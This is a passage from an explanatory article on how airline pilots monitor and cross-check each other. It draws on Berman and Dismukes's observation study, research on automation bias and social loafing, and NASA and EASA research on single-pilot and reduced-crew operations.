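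Of these steps, only the cross-check can catch a wrong altitude before the automation acts on it. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, describe a similar error involving speed. As the aircraft climbed through 9,000 feet, the first officer accepted a speed restriction of 270 knots above 10,000 feet. The captain entered and activated a 270-knot climb, and the aircraft accelerated at once, breaking the 250-knot limit below 10,000 feet. The automation had followed the entry correctly, so it had no fault to report. A colleague who compared the entry with the clearance before the captain activated it could have prevented the error.

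### When both pilots miss the same event

If each pilot misses an event with probability m, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². Their misses may also be correlated, meaning that one pilot is more likely to miss the event when the other does. With a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes:

`P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)`

In the pooled simulator studies, pilots missed 41 percent of surprises inside the cockpit. The table uses that figure for each pilot.

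| Correlation between the pilots' misses (ρ) | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 17% |
| 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 1 (they always miss together) | 41% |

Two pilots can miss the same events without influencing each other, because a heavy workload affects both at once. Suppose they are busy half the time, and each misses 70 percent of events in busy periods and 12 percent in quiet ones. Each pilot's average is still 41 percent. Even if their misses are independent within each period, both pilots miss the same 25 percent of events overall. Shared scanning habits, like those of Jarvis's 737 crews, have a similar effect.

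Shared expectations can lead pilots to miss the same error on several checks in a row. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation control set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The crew missed the setting during their preflight procedure and again on two checklists. They later lost consciousness, and the aircraft crashed when its fuel ran out, killing all 121 people on board. Pilots who have found a switch in its normal position on hundreds of flights may see what they expect each time they look, so repeated checks may not be independent. If they were independent, and each missed the switch one time in ten, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 flights.

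Having a partner can also make each person check less, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two laboratory experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' detections combined, the teams did no better than one person.

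A loss of that size can cancel the second person's contribution. For example, someone who finds eight of nine failures alone would find six after a 25 percent drop. If two such people missed failures independently, both would miss the same one in nine, so together they would find eight, the same number as one person working alone. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals.

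Airline pilots know their partner and share responsibility for passengers, so they may loaf less than people in a laboratory. But crews still show automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, teams were as likely as individuals to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to announce. Related studies found that the bias persisted in both professional pilots and students, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation did.

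### Sixty flights from the observer's seat

Ben Berman, an airline pilot, watched crews from the cockpit's spare seat on 60 scheduled flights at three airlines. He recorded every deviation he saw from written procedures, however small. He and Key Dismukes, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, used the word "deviation" rather than "error" because some were sensible responses to circumstances.

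| Where the deviation occurred | Example | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | Answering without looking at the item | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring | Omitting a callout or a cross-check | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Flying, planning and setting up systems | Leaving the ignition off before icing cloud | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| All | | 899 | 161 (18%) |

Crews averaged 15 deviations per flight. When one pilot deviated, the other corrected it only about 11 percent of the time, and those corrections made up 63 percent of the total. Controllers and other people made 19 percent of the corrections, and the pilots who had deviated made most of the rest.

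Crews corrected 14 of 18 mistakes on the panel where pilots select the autopilot's modes and targets, but only one of 113 omitted cross-checks. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots catch deviations that have obvious consequences. A skipped cross-check usually has none because the setting is already right. Crews also omitted or delayed the "one thousand to go" call about a third of the time, often making it only after an automatic chime. A call prompted by the chime still draws attention to the level-off, but it is no longer a reminder independent of the equipment.

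Berman could not tell an unnoticed deviation from one that a pilot chose to ignore, so pilots may have noticed more deviations than the 18 percent figure suggests. In a detailed analysis of 31 flights, 89 percent of deviations had no discernible outcome, and 8.5 percent led to an undesired state such as a wrong speed or a misconfigured system. Other researchers reported correction rates of 36 percent on airline flights and 63 percent in a simulator, probably in part because they recorded fewer trivial deviations.

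The study had only one observer, so the consistency of his records could not be checked, and he had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. But he watched working crews on ordinary flights, which few studies of monitoring have done. Many of the crews' deviations went uncorrected, though Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on fewer than 1 percent of opportunities.

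Rank affected how often the monitoring pilot corrected the other pilot's deviations. Captains corrected 27.9 percent of first officers' deviations, while first officers corrected 12.1 percent of captains'. The observations do not show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less likely to mention the ones they noticed. In earlier simulator research, captains tended to give commands, while first officers tended to hint. The pilots' most common reason for staying silent was that the error seemed minor, followed by not having noticed it.

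Silence was most worrying on the 11 approaches that became unstable, with the speed, path, thrust or configuration outside the airline's limits. Nine were still unstable at the height where the rules required a go-around, but only one of those crews went around. No monitoring pilot on any of the flights said what was wrong and by how much, as in "twenty knots fast". The airlines' procedures did not require such callouts, but Dismukes and Berman think they could help an overloaded pilot and make it easier for a first officer to object.

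Crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. This fits the idea that pilots coordinate better once they know each other's habits, although the small sample makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

### Practising the watch, and the flying

The FAA expanded its guidance on standard procedures in 2003 to cover monitoring, and its 2017 revision treats monitoring as a task with defined duties. The Flight Safety Foundation's 2014 guide to flight path monitoring, written by an industry working group, advises pilots to look more often when the aircraft is about to turn, climb, descend or change speed, and to move other work, such as reading charts or making announcements, to quieter periods. This resembles the earlier checking model with a deadline, since a pilot has less time to catch a mistake near a level-off than in steady cruise.

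Berman saw pilots use techniques that made a check harder to do without thinking. One first officer pointed at each item on the overhead panel as he called it out. Another entered a change in the flight management computer, then paused until the captain had looked at it. A captain about to set up the cockpit asked, "Are you watching me?" These techniques plausibly make a colleague look, but an observer who sees one work cannot tell how many errors it prevents over a year.

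Dismukes and Berman recommend stricter requirements to challenge deviations, training on why people overlook familiar things, and detailed feedback on monitoring. They believe these measures would help but did not test them. Feedback has the most direct experimental support, since expecting individual feedback eliminated the loafing in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. Pilots rarely get such feedback in normal flying because skipping a cross-check, unlike mishandling the controls, usually has no noticeable effect on the flight.

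In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because continuous use of automation could weaken their skills. Its 2022 guidance on flight path management also recommends regular practice flying by hand, in training and on ordinary flights.

In a 2014 experiment, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to see which skills fade. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

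The association does not show that mind wandering caused the loss, and 16 pilots are too few to say how fast such skills fade. But a monitoring pilot needs the weaker skills to judge whether an automated turn or descent makes sense. Hand-flying an approach while following the flight director's cues would exercise manual control but leave most of this thinking to the computer. To practise the thinking, a pilot would have to work out the descent or position first, then compare the answer with the display.

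### One pilot in the simulator

In 2012, NASA began studying whether scheduled airliners could fly with a single pilot, using workshops, analyses and simulations (Johnson, *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*). In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues distinguish single-pilot flying from reduced-crew flying, in which a long-haul aircraft carries more than one pilot but has fewer at the controls for part of the trip. In their single-pilot concept, the pilot would have support from advanced automation, people on the ground or both.

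Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA, working with the FAA, compared two-pilot, reduced-crew and single-pilot flying with eighteen US airline crews in a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, who analysed a drive-shaft failure from the research, say it was done because accident statistics list the crew as a cause in over 60 percent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. As Pritchett pointed out, such figures leave out the accidents that crews prevent.

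In normal flight, the two-pilot crews rated their workload almost as high as the single pilots did, although a questionnaire afterwards showed a significant difference between the crew arrangements. The differences were clearer during failures, when the single pilots had a significantly higher workload than the two-pilot crews, and pilots judged both safety and performance to be significantly worse with one pilot. Even so, pilots in every arrangement overcame the effects of all the failures.

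That last result shows that one trained airline pilot can handle some serious failures in a present-day cockpit. It is weak evidence that one pilot is as safe as two, because a pilot can land safely despite errors that would matter on another day, and we can learn little about rare accidents from a few successes. The comparison also involved different crews, so individual ability may have contributed to the differences. On the other hand, the cockpit had none of the aids that designers would add for a pilot flying alone.

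NASA also tested how two pilots work together from different places, as they might if one moved to the ground. Joel Lachter and colleagues had crews fly difficult scenarios side by side and in separate rooms. The crews could manage the flights when apart, but they preferred to sit together, and when they were apart it was sometimes unclear who had done what. Pilots in a shared cockpit can see a colleague's hand move toward a switch, but on separate displays they see only the switch change position, and can mistake a colleague's action for something the automation did unasked. A remote partner would therefore need a display showing who made each change, as well as a voice link.

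### When the second pilot is asleep

Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether this could be as safe as two-pilot operations. The researchers used literature reviews, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one in an A320 and one in an A350. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the results.

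Pilots may already take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, but the new rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and the lone pilots reported boredom throughout.

Waking the colleague does not immediately restore a normal crew. Earlier research found that grogginess after sleep can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. When an unexpected event ended the rest early, crews struggled to work as a team again. They responded to an engine fire as well as crews without a rest period, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants. In the failure experiments, most pilots found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a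 fixed time.

A pilot handling a medical emergency alone made an error of judgement in choosing a diversion airport. No system on board flagged the error, and the crew found and corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. One case is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

The second pilot also monitors the first. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot became ill at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes away on average. A visitor might also miss confusion that a colleague would notice in conversation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could measure all forms of incapacitation, and eye trackers may work poorly in bad light or when a pilot wears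 sunglasses.

Some of the automation meant to support a lone pilot would also give that pilot more unrequested actions to monitor. The researchers assume that single-pilot aircraft would fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres and start emergency descents automatically. Both could save time in an emergency, but they could also surprise a pilot who has nobody beside them to say what the aircraft is doing.

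Rutten and colleagues concluded that the industry cannot currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, mainly because of pilot incapacitation, the loss of cross-checks and grogginess after sleep. Toilet breaks are also a problem, since healthy pilots take one about every two hours on average. The conclusion does not show that the concept could never be safe. The researchers could not judge how well several planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details.

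### The dispute over the second seat

EASA's conclusion also covers flights with only one pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the agency's report, which used current cockpits as its reference. The agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. AFM's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) attributes the pause partly to union opposition. The technical findings alone would have justified the pause, because EASA had required equal safety from the start.

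The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, draws a stronger conclusion in a paper for the 42nd Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency. It argues that automation can add to the safety of two pilots but cannot make up for removing one, and it doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The study supports IFALPA's list of present risks, but evidence about today's cockpits cannot establish what future cockpits could do.

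In the United States, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) points out that federal rules require at least two pilots in the cockpit of large passenger and cargo aircraft. It also cites polls in which the public disapproves of smaller crews. The polls may matter to airlines and politicians, but they don't measure how often a second pilot prevents an accident. All the unions have a direct interest in keeping pilots' jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots.

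Manufacturers told the European researchers that existing automation, with further systems, procedures and training, could support longer periods with one pilot at the controls. They said the aircraft would have equipment to monitor that pilot but did not describe its performance. *Single-pilot airline operations* reports that most major manufacturers and avionics suppliers were working on single-pilot aircraft. AFM expected Airbus to continue its research after EASA's pause. Dubois reports in *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate* that Airbus is making progress with the technology, even as the view that two people should stay in the cockpit gains support.

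### Which checks a machine can take over

The case for a machine partner varies from one part of the second pilot's work to another.

| What the second pilot does | Possible machine substitute | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the position of a switch | Electronic checklist with sensors | Works for closed-loop items, but crews may trust the list over the system |
| Warns that a selected altitude is near | Altitude chime | Prompts the crew, but cannot tell whether they selected the right altitude |
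| Notices that a colleague is unwell | Eye, heart or activity sensors | No system yet matches a colleague |
| Takes over and lands | Autoland | One emergency landing in a small aircraft, with a conscious crew |
| Questions a plan or a diversion | Planning aid that explains its advice | Pilots like it, but researchers have not shown that it catches their bad decisions |

Machines do best at comparing a measured value with a known standard. If controllers sent clearances as data messages, a computer could do more of the second pilot's checking this way, by comparing the cleared altitude with the one the pilot selected. Fatigue and deference to the captain would not affect its checks. The computer would still need a way to detect when a correctly entered clearance no longer suits the aircraft, for example because a passenger is sick or there is a storm ahead.

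A machine monitor can also share the weaknesses of the automation it checks. If both take their airspeed from the same blocked probe, their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, and the second check adds almost nothing. A second pilot may overlook the same word on a display as the first, but can also hear the engines, remember what the controller said and ask the first pilot what they meant to do.
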